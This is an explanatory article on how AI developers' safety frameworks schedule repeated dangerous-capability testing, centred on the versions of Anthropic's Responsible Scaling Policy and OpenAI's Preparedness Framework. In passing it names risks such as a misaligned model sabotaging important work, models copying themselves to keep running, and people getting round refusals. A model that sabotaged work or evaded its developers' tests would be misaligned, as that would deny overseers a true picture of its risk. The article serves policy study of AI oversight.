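# How often AI developers' safety frameworks require models to be tested again

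## What an evaluation schedule is

An evaluation schedule is the set of rules an AI developer uses to decide when to test a model for dangerous capabilities and when to test it again. Most developers test for the same few capabilities: help with building biological weapons, cyberattacks on important systems, and the automation of AI research. The developer can release a model that scores low with ordinary precautions, but must first protect one that scores high better against theft and misuse. A result applies only to the model as it was on the day of the test, and models change, so the developer also has to decide how soon to repeat the test and whether to set that date in advance.

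Developers that write these rules down do so in a *safety framework*, a published policy on how the company tests for severe risks and what it does when a model turns out to pose one. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks are built around an if-then rule. The developer describes in advance a level of dangerous ability, called a *capability threshold*, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Applying the rule requires recent tests, because without them nobody knows whether a model has reached the threshold.

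### Where the practice came from

The idea dates from 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) credits it to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, while Anthropic credited the Alignment Research Center. METR began as a team inside that centre, so the two accounts agree. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and described it as having two parts: the if-then levels and frequent tests "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve".

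In May 2024 the practice spread to much of the industry. At the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and to monitor how close its models come to them. The companies also agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". The text sets no interval for repeating an assessment, so each company had to write its own schedule.

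Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve developers that had published frameworks. At about that time, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had published none, including the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Developers also keep revising their frameworks, so a claim about what a framework requires needs a version number and a date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

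### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability test measures how far a model can carry out a harmful task, or how much it helps a person do so. For biological weapons, one of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Testers can't check that directly, so they measure related abilities.

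METR describes how Anthropic did this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Anthropic ran uplift trials, which are experiments that measure how much access to the model helps novices. It also tested how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. These tests require very different amounts of effort. A computer can run and mark LAB-Bench automatically, whereas an uplift trial needs volunteers, supervision and experts to grade the work.

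Several frameworks therefore have two tiers. A *light test* is a cheap, mostly automated check that the developer uses to decide whether a model needs closer study. The *full battery*, which some frameworks call a comprehensive evaluation, is the complete set of dangerous-capability tests, including expert red-teaming (specialists try to draw harmful help out of the model) and human trials. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, compares its models with other organisations' models on public benchmarks. If a G42 model scores lower than one that evaluators have firmly placed below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too and does no further testing.

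If a light test raises a false alarm, the developer runs a full battery of tests that it did not need, but if the light test misses a danger, nobody runs the full battery and the dangerous model still appears safe. It also matters which tier of testing a commitment covers. Microsoft's commitment to assess models at least every six months, for example, applies to its light test, and the company carries out the deeper assessment only if the light test gives it reason to.

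### One model, from training to retirement

The first stage of building a model is *pretraining*, in which the developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This can take months. Along the way the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called *checkpoints*, and can test any of them. Meta's plan starts with evaluations on a first checkpoint. An early checkpoint follows instructions badly, though, so a low score from it is weak evidence about the finished model.

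Post-training comes next. Much of it is now *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Abilities can rise steeply at this stage, and a test at the end of pretraining misses that rise. Google DeepMind gives the end of a pretraining or post-training run as an example of when automated benchmarks might be due.

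Then the developer's own staff and systems usually start using the model, which is called *internal deployment*. This happens before any public release, and some models are never released. Internal deployment is easy to overlook because no customers are involved, but a thief can already steal the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), and the model may already be writing the company's code. A framework that requires tests only before public release does not cover this period.

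Developers conventionally run the full set of evaluations at release. Afterward, they may ship an improved version, connect the model to new tools, let customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), or allow it more computing time per answer. Each of these changes is a natural occasion for another test. A model that hasn't changed may also need retesting after some time, because people may start using it differently.

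### Three ways to set the date

With a *fixed interval*, a developer tests again after a set period. Naver, the South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every three months. A *trigger* is an event or a measured change that requires a new test whenever it occurs. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, called for a full set of tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute. A *stage review* is an assessment that a model must pass before it moves to the next stage. Amazon, for example, runs its deepest evaluations before it deploys a frontier model. Developers can combine these approaches. Naver tests sooner than three months if performance has increased sixfold.

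How many frameworks contain an evaluation schedule depends on what counts as one. METR found something on the timing of evaluations in nine of the twelve frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on evaluation frequency. The results differ because METR recorded whether a framework covers timing, which includes a promise to test before deployment, while Stelling and colleagues gave marks for a commitment to test at regular intervals.

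Only Anthropic got full marks, for naming both a time interval and a rise in compute, and that score appears to rest on text that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The scores are also based only on companies' documents, and a company may test more or less often than it has promised.

### Effective compute

The most common measured trigger is based on *effective compute*. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train a model. More compute generally produces a better model, but so do better training methods. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that models trained by different methods can be compared on one scale.

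Suppose a new method reaches with one unit of compute what the old method reached with two. Algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Now the developer trains its next model with this method and with three times as much compute as before:

3 (compute) × 2 (efficiency) = 6 (effective compute)

The new model should be about as capable as one trained by the old method with six times the compute, so a fourfold trigger would require a full battery of tests. Raw compute rose only threefold, which would not meet the trigger on its own. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a similar calculation in a footnote, where a threefold rise in compute and a threefold rise in efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup".

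The model used as the baseline matters as much as the multiplier. If each release has twice the effective compute of the one before, a developer that compares only consecutive releases will never reach a fourfold threshold, and so will never run the test battery, however much compute grows overall. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework closed this gap by comparing each model with the last one that had been comprehensively assessed. Under that rule, the second release after an assessed model has four times that model's effective compute and triggers a new assessment.

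However, effective compute works tolerably well for large training runs but poorly for the many small improvements that come afterwards, such as fine-tuning and better tools. In version 2.2, as quoted by METR, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no metric for these and instead counted six months of accumulated improvements as a reason to test again.

### Why a result ages when the model does not change

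A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may fail a biology test because it declines to answer, so the testers don't learn what it could do for someone who gets around the refusal. *Elicitation* means drawing out the model's full ability. Testers write better prompts, train the refusals away, connect the model to a search engine or a program that runs code, give it more computing time, or wrap it in *scaffolding*, software that lets it plan and work through a task in many steps.

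Testers can never be sure they have found everything a model can do. In its framework, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". After the test, people outside the company keep inventing prompts, tools and scaffolds that the testers did not have. The resulting rise in measured ability, with the weights unchanged, is the *elicitation gain*. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks when the developer tests it, and six months later the same weights in a better scaffold solve 45. The elicitation gain is 15 tasks, and the old result is out of date even though nobody has trained the model further.

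Stelling and colleagues point out that better scaffolding and new methods of attack can make existing safeguards inadequate even if the model's capabilities stay constant. Few frameworks provide for this. Of the twelve companies they scored, seven got 10% or less for explaining how improvements after training affect their assessments, and ten got 10% or less for monitoring outside changes such as the skill of attackers or the falling cost of elicitation.

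Developers can allow for some of this by acting early. The *safety buffer* is the distance between the level at which a developer acts and the level at which the danger begins. Suppose, with the same invented test, that a model becomes dangerous at 60 tasks and the developer strengthens its safeguards at 45, which leaves a buffer of 15 tasks. A model that scores 44 is released with ordinary safeguards. An elicitation gain of 15 tasks then takes it to 59, one short of danger, without any further training. Another round of reinforcement learning in the meantime would use up the rest of the buffer.

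The length of a safe interval between tests depends on the size of the buffer, so a developer that wants to test less often has to act at a lower score. Stelling and colleagues argue for such buffers because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly.

### A date for the test and a date for the report

Some schedules that look like test schedules set deadlines for reports instead. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026. Each report has a coverage date, at most 30 days before publication, which determines which models it must cover but not when they were last tested. METR describes similar rules in law. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires an updated report on a developer's most capable models at least every six months. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a summary of risks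 from internal use every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

A test schedule sets when a developer must gather new evidence about a model's risk, whereas a report schedule only sets when it must write down what it believes about that risk. Suppose a developer runs the full set of tests in January, releases the model in February, and reports in April and October. It can base both reports on the January results. By October, those results are nine months old and don't reflect the improvements in elicitation made since January, but the developer has still met every deadline in its framework.

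A report deadline gives a developer some reason to test again, because the developer must defend a conclusion about the present and the old results may no longer support it. The strength of that reason depends on what the report must contain. G42 promises internal reports with detailed results of its capability evaluations at least once every six months, which is close to a schedule for the tests themselves. A duty to describe the overall level of risk is weaker, because a developer can meet it by arguing that nothing important has changed since the last set of tests, and only another test would show whether that is right.

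## Anthropic: from fixed test intervals to reports every three to six months

In 2023, Anthropic promised to test its Claude models for dangerous capabilities every three months. It lengthened the interval to six months in 2024 and dropped it in February 2026, when it began publishing scheduled reports instead. Two of the nine versions of the company's safety policy, versions 2.0 and 3.0, changed the rule on repeat tests.

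| Version | In force from | Rule for repeating tests | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | A fourfold rise since the last full battery, or six months of accumulated improvements | No numerical safety buffer |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | As in 2.0 | New weapons threshold; two thresholds for AI research instead of one |
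| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | As in 2.0 | Narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | None | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | None | Clearer threshold for AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | None | Larger role for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | None | New wording for one weapons threshold and for analyses between reports |
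| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | None | Coverage date up to 30 days before a report |

### The 2023 rule

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, a scale that borrows from the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running on its own. Testers looked for warning signs that a model was approaching the next level.

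Anthropic required those tests to be repeated after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required them every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. A model that has finished training uses no more training compute, so without the three-month rule a released model might never have been due for another test.

The fourfold trigger came with a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic wanted the alarm to go off while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the level that worried it. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so that the alarm should go off at 100. In the worst case the testers examine a model at 99 units, find nothing, and let training continue to the next test:

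99 × 4 = 396

This time the alarm goes off, and the model is still short of 600. The room that remains is

600 ÷ 396 ≈ 1.5

so effective compute can grow by another half while the testers finish their work. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval for this reason, so that training could safely go on during the tests. If both had been sixfold, the second test would have come at 594 units, with almost no room left. For more dangerous models Anthropic thought it might test at every doubling. The second test would then come at 198 units and leave threefold room.

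In the worst case, any gain from elicitation had to fit within the same factor of 1.5. The calculation also assumes that testers can recognise a model that is a factor of six away from danger, which turned out to be the scheme's weak point.

Anthropic set a specific warning threshold for one danger, a model that could survive and replicate without human help. Testers would use tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and the policy listed five as placeholders. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic thought developers could easily improve on a 10% success rate. The warning was triggered when the model passed half the tasks, a threshold Anthropic deliberately set low to create the buffer. This is a plausible early warning, but passing half the tasks does not necessarily correspond to a sixth of the compute. Connecting the two requires a forecast of how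 fast the score rises as training continues.

Anthropic promised to fine-tune unfinished checkpoints before testing them, to make tests during a training run more reliable. It relied on the buffer to cover any capabilities the tests still missed.

The policy also specified what Anthropic would do after an alarm. If the protections for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they were not, it would pause training and study the model. If a model had already passed the next level, staff would immediately lock down its weights and senior managers would decide whether to delete them. If a released model proved able to pass tests it had earlier failed, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers. Because these decisions depended on test results, the date and quality of each test mattered.

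### The review of October 2024

When Anthropic introduced version 2.0, it reviewed its first year under the policy. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short of its own rules. It had finished its most recent evaluations at the time three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N (keeping the best of several answers) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason in steps before answering). In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, testers had not designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. Testers had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with ones they considered stronger, although one reading of the policy required the company to amend the text first.

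Anthropic judged that its own lapses posed minimal risk and thought the tests were unlikely to have substantially understated any model's abilities. The missing techniques are more serious than the three-day lapse, because testing without them can produce a falsely low score that lets a model through. The missing buffer is more serious still, because the calculation that justified testing at every fourfold rise depends on a known gap between the warning level and the dangerous level. Anthropic said it had relied on observation and rough predictions, which it considered adequate while capabilities rose smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need numerical predictions later.

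In response to the late test, Anthropic doubled the interval to six months in version 2.0. It explains in its changelog that the three-month cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods. It also said the three extra days had improved elicitation and therefore the evaluations.

The review supports this reasoning only in part. A team in a hurry could well leave out chain-of-thought prompting, but it is one of the easiest techniques to use, and a checklist would catch its absence. Anthropic responded by starting to track such gaps. The buffer failed for a different reason, since Anthropic says its techniques could not yet predict one with confidence. More time between tests might help researchers work on that problem, but would not solve it. An overrun of three days in about ninety supports allowing a few extra days, but not another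 three months.

Anthropic could also have reduced the work without waiting longer between tests. The 2023 rule let testers start with a simple test and skip the harder ones if the model did badly on it. A light test every three months and a full set every six would have given the teams more time for the full tests and still provided an early warning in between. Version 2.0 introduced a separate light test but set no date for it.

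The longer interval may still have been the right choice. A rushed test that misses an ability can do more harm than an old test, because the company goes on relying on the false result, and outsiders cannot see how Anthropic's teams divided their three months. Version 2.0's change to the buffer is harder to defend. Anthropic replaced the sixfold figure, and a rule about spending 1% of compute on elicitation, with general requirements to match the efforts of likely attackers and to estimate informally how further training would affect the results. It said the science was not mature enough for a precise buffer. That is probably true, but a longer gap between tests calls for a larger buffer, and Anthropic lengthened the gap and stopped specifying the buffer's size in the same version.

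### How the six-month rule worked

Under version 2.0, Anthropic first ran a light test, called a preliminary assessment, on new and existing models as needed to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo the full set of tests. A model counted as notably more capable if it had four times the effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods.

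The first condition used a new measure of effective compute. In 2023 Anthropic tracked it through general signs of capability, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Version 2.0 based it on performance in areas that matter for the thresholds, such as coding and science. If a score on tests in these areas normally rises from 40 to 55 when a developer uses four times the compute, a model that scores 55 has met the condition. Anthropic called this an open research question and kept the right to replace the measure.

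The second condition required a full battery of tests once six months of improvements had built up. Suppose Anthropic had completed a full battery on a model in January and released a successor in April with twice the effective compute. The successor would have met neither condition, so the policy would not have required further testing at that point. By July, Anthropic would have had to run a full battery even though no model had come near a fourfold rise in effective compute. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order one at any time.

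A model that met either condition went on to a full set of tests, called a comprehensive assessment. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in techniques available to a moderately well-funded group. To do this, it had to identify the most likely routes to harm and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Testers had to assume that attackers might steal the model or get round its refusals, so they tested versions without safety training and gave them at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools.

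They also had to forecast how much further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next round. This forecast served the same purpose as the sixfold buffer had in 2023. Anthropic left some margin because a customer might fine-tune the model or a thief might modify it in the months after a test, but conceded that the future effects were very difficult to estimate.

In the last step, the capability decision, staff compiled the findings in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the model was far enough below the thresholds. If they chose to release it, they first shared the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. If the company could not show that the model was safe under the existing protections, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed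 the threshold. When a model was just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold rise until stronger protections were in place, which brought the next test forward.

Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and make its decision within about a month of meeting either condition. A full set of tests could therefore be about seven months old before its replacement was ready, with six months to meet the condition and one to do the work. Under the 2023 rule, the limit was three months, which Anthropic exceeded by three days.

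The schedule also did not cover cyberattacks, which had no threshold in these versions. Anthropic put them on a list for ongoing assessment and said that it would test for them before or after deployment, so a model could reach customers before anyone had tested its hacking ability under the policy. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 changed which capabilities would require stronger protection and which attackers that protection had to stop, but they did not change any of this timing.

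### What version 3.0 replaced

Version 3.0 removed the light test, both conditions for the full battery, and the capability decision. In the post announcing it, Anthropic (2026) blamed the thresholds more than the tests. The company had expected to be able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, but models came close to the thresholds and then stayed in a range where the evidence was inconclusive.

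Anthropic gave biology as an example. Its models now passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But it could not argue strongly that the risk was high either, because good answers to test questions do not prove that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

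Anthropic's two other reasons were that governments had acted slowly and that a single company might find the protections for higher levels impossible to build. In the policy, Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. In 2023 it had committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could not provide the protections that a level required. It now separates the measures it will take whatever its rivals do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It kept a commitment to delay highly capable models in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In version 3.1 it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances.

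This matters for the schedule because the old policy set in advance what decision would follow from the test results, whereas under version 3.0 the results inform a broader judgement about risk, which Anthropic publishes in a *Risk Report*. A report describes how a model could cause a catastrophe, the evidence on its capabilities and behaviour, the protections in place, and the reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk.

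### Risk Reports in version 3.4

Version 3.4 keeps the reporting interval from version 3.0 but changes which models a report must cover. Reports originally had to cover every model that was public on the day of publication. Under version 3.4, they cover the models that are public on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said it wanted the reports to be more thorough than the system cards it publishes with new models, and that a cut-off would spare the writers from adding recent changes at short notice. It made a similar argument in 2024, when it also loosened a deadline for the sake of quality.

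The cut-off can add a month to the wait. If Anthropic publishes a report on 31 July with a coverage date of 1 July, it can leave out a model released on 2 July. The next report would be due by 31 January, so that model might not appear in a report for almost seven months.

To shorten such gaps, Anthropic also publishes analyses of single models between reports. It must do so when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The comparison covers chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and the risk that a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) sabotages important work. The old policy defined "notably more capable" numerically, whereas the new one leaves "significantly" to the company's judgement. A series of modest improvements could therefore go without a separate analysis,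 although the regular reports must eventually include each public model.

Internal models have a separate rule. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model within 30 days. The policy does not say how soon after internal deployment Anthropic must make this determination, so staff may have been using the model for weeks before the 30 days begin. The determination requires evidence about what the model can do, which in most cases means testing it. The 30-day deadline therefore does not cover this testing, the step that most needs a deadline.

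Anthropic has also narrowed the range of risks that bring an internal model into a report. In version 3.0 it counted significant additional risks under any of its thresholds, including weapons. In version 3.4 it counts only misalignment and automated research. This makes some sense, since a company can watch its own staff more closely than it can watch the public. That reasoning doesn't cover theft, because anyone who steals an internal model's weights also gets its knowledge of biology.

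Versions 2.0 to 2.2 instead set conditions that a model had to meet before Anthropic could deploy it or even store it, and their deployment standard covered use by employees as well as customers. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic decides to use a high-risk model internally between reports, it reviews that decision in the next Risk Report and says whether it still seems reasonable. This review can improve later decisions, but it happens after the model has already been used.

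### No interval for the tests

Version 3.4 does not set a date for repeating dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and each report must give evaluation results for every model it covers. Anthropic can meet that requirement with results from an earlier report. The post that introduced version 3.0 explains the new approach at some length but does not mention the end of the six-month rule.

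The best argument for dropping the rule comes from Anthropic's account of the biology tests. If a model already passes nearly all the quick tests, repeating them in six months will show nothing new, and the company has already put stronger protections in place. Its staff would do better to spend the time on slower, more informative studies. This argument is persuasive for the weapons threshold that covers people with basic training, for which Anthropic activated its level 3 protections in May 2025. It is weaker for thresholds that a model has not clearly reached, such as the automation of AI research, because the company needs to notice when those results change.

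Outside assessors have valued the fixed rule, and Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks for it. Others can also check whether a company has followed such a rule. Anthropic could report an overrun of three days in 2024 because the policy set a deadline. Under version 3.4, a test result can be three or twelve months old without breaking any rule.

Outside reviewers might still catch an old result. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer can check whether the reports came out on time, but has no rule to apply about how old a test can be. External reviewers of a Risk Report could object that its evidence is out of date, because Anthropic asks them whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning holds. The policy requires this external review only when a report covers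 a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the report omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its models did not yet require external review, though it was already piloting it.

### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude Opus 4.6

By early 2026, Anthropic's decisions had come to rely heavily on judgement. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, which was the ability to do all the work of a remote junior researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

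Anthropic therefore published a second kind of evidence, a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. That promise was tied to new models, and Anthropic kept it while the six-month rule was still in force, so it did more than the policy's calendar required.

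The announcement reports the conclusion but not which checkpoints Anthropic tested, when it tested them, or whether it did so before staff began to use the model. How much a test result shows depends on those details, and no version of Anthropic's policy from 3.0 on requires it to publish the dates.

### A wait before new models help to build their successors

Anthropic made a new commitment about internal use on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The essay sets out principles for legislation and steps that the company is taking voluntarily.

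The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that, as one of those steps, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the wait could grow over time. The aim is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei also proposes a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up.

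Under version 3.4, Anthropic could use a new model internally to work on its successor immediately and publish an analysis later. The 14-day wait partly closes this gap by giving testers some time before the model can influence the next one. This matters because a capable model that does research inside the company could affect both how its successor learns and how staff judge whether the successor is safe.

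Two weeks is short for a full set of tests, however. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed about a month for the tests and the decision that followed, twice as long as the new wait. Testers could start on late checkpoints before training ends, or run light tests in the 14 days and leave the slower work until afterwards. The proposed legal wait would be long enough to run a month-long set of tests two or three times, with time left to act on the results.

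A waiting period leaves time for tests but does not require them. The essay also discusses risk assessments for internal training and deployment. If those assessments need new test results, the two measures together would amount to a stage review for the period in which Anthropic's reporting rules are weakest. They would do less for models already in use, because an elicitation gain does not start the 14-day wait. The three-month interval of 2023 was meant to catch that kind of change.

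## OpenAI: from tests at every doubling of compute to reviews at each stage

In December 2023, OpenAI promised to test its models at every doubling of effective compute, when Anthropic was testing at every fourfold increase. OpenAI dropped the promise in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its own rule. Since then, OpenAI has tied its tests to events, mainly the release of a model. In November 2026, it described reviews that a model must pass before staff can use it for practical work, and again before the public can use it.

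### The doubling rule of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research unaided. Testers would grade each risk from low to critical twice, with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its grades with safeguards were medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were high or lower. Like Anthropic's policy of the same year, the framework set out in advance what would follow from a test result.

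OpenAI intended to run the tests "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. It planned to run them whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough.

If training takes a model from 100 units of effective compute to 1,600, the doubling rule requires OpenAI to test it at about 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 units, while a fourfold rule would require tests only at 400 and 1,600. The doubling rule requires twice as many tests because a fourfold rise is two doublings, but it ensures that a model's effective compute can at most double between tests.

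OpenAI relied on forecasts instead of adding a numerical safety buffer to the rule. In one of the document's hypothetical scenarios, the Preparedness team, which runs the tests, discovers a much more effective way of prompting. New estimates based on it suggest that a model still in training will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. The team asks for an urgent review, and OpenAI stops developing the model until safeguards are ready. A trigger based only on compute would not have led to this review, because the better prompting used no additional compute.

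In the same scenario, the team continues "regular monthly evaluations". This is the closest the document comes to setting a fixed interval for tests. Its actual monthly commitment was to a report, which the Preparedness team had to send to the company's leaders, its board and an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group. The recipients could change how often they received it.

OpenAI did not specify how to measure effective compute or which earlier test to count from, so two people could apply the doubling rule in good faith and get different test dates. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on this version, points out that the thresholds have to allow for elicitation gains after deployment, however often models are tested.

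### What version 2 put in its place

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of the policy, has no compute trigger or calendar interval for tests, though OpenAI promises to review the framework itself at least once a year. The twelve changes listed in its change log do not include the end of the doubling rule. Version 2 also drops the monthly report.

Version 2 tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches *High* if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and *Critical* if it opens an unprecedented new route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against misuse of a High model before releasing it. A Critical model needs safeguards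 during development too, so a test just before release would be too late to show that they were needed.

The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. A Safeguards Report sets out how a model could cause severe harm, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. OpenAI gives four examples of what it covers:

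- every frontier model that it plans to release
- AI agents that substantially extend what models can do, including significant agents that only its own staff use
- an existing model that it offers in a significantly different way, for instance by publishing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if the change makes the old reports unreliable
- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models that learn from a larger one) whose capabilities rise unexpectedly far

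Under version 2, OpenAI also promises to select "an appropriate checkpoint" to test during development if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. This is what remains of the 2023 rule, which required a test each time compute doubled. Testing a checkpoint now depends on a forecast instead, and OpenAI chooses which checkpoint to test.

### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

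OpenAI runs *scalable evaluations* on every covered model before deployment. These automated tests measure abilities related to the capability threshold and correspond to the light tests in other frameworks. For each test, OpenAI sets an *indicative threshold* in advance, a score at which the model may have become dangerous. Testers use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses.

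Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the real threshold, or ask for a *deep dive*. A deep dive can include red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies and evaluations by outside organisations, so it comes closest to a full battery of tests.

OpenAI does not commit to a deep dive at any particular score. It mentions "periodic deeper dives" to validate the automated tests but doesn't say how often they will happen. This omission matters because the deep dives check whether the automated tests are still a good guide to what models can do. Suppose a deep dive shows that models scoring 60 on an automated biology test are of little use to a novice, and OpenAI sets the indicative threshold at 70. A year later, models are better at using laboratory software, and one that scores 60 is now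 a real help. That model still scores below the threshold, however often OpenAI runs the test, and OpenAI would need another deep dive to learn that the threshold is too high.

### How an update comes to be tested again

An update to an existing model is tested again only if OpenAI decides that the framework covers it. OpenAI says in a footnote that a model fine-tuned, distilled or compressed from one below the High capability threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. In ambiguous cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

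OpenAI has to test an update whose abilities have risen unexpectedly far, but the most reliable way to find out whether they have is to test it. OpenAI could solve this by running the automated suite on every update and using the scores to choose which ones need more attention. It may well do so, but version 2 requires the suite only for models that the framework already covers.

Small changes can also add up. Take an automated test with an indicative threshold of 70 and a released model that scores 52. OpenAI ships three updates, each of which adds seven points:

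52 → 59 → 66 → 73

Each update improves only slightly on the one before, so none looks like an unexpected jump, but the last crosses the capability threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy dealt with this by comparing each model with the last one that had undergone a full set of tests. OpenAI's version 2 has no such baseline. OpenAI can still catch the third update by treating it as a new frontier model, but the company decides whether to classify it that way.

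The exception for risks that a Safeguards Report already addresses is easier to defend. If OpenAI has protected a model as High in biology, another test that puts its successor at High changes little. It is then more useful to ask whether the successor could be Critical, and version 2 still leaves that question to be answered.

### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case, whether the evidence is sufficient and whether to order a deep dive. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates). Leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group. Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse decisions.

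Version 2 has no fixed schedule for outside testing. OpenAI promises to work with independent testers if it thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Wherever version 2 could have set a number, it relies on the judgement of people inside the company. This doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions, but it means OpenAI has no testing deadline that it could miss, as Anthropic did in 2024.

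### Why OpenAI gave up the trigger, and what its reason leaves out

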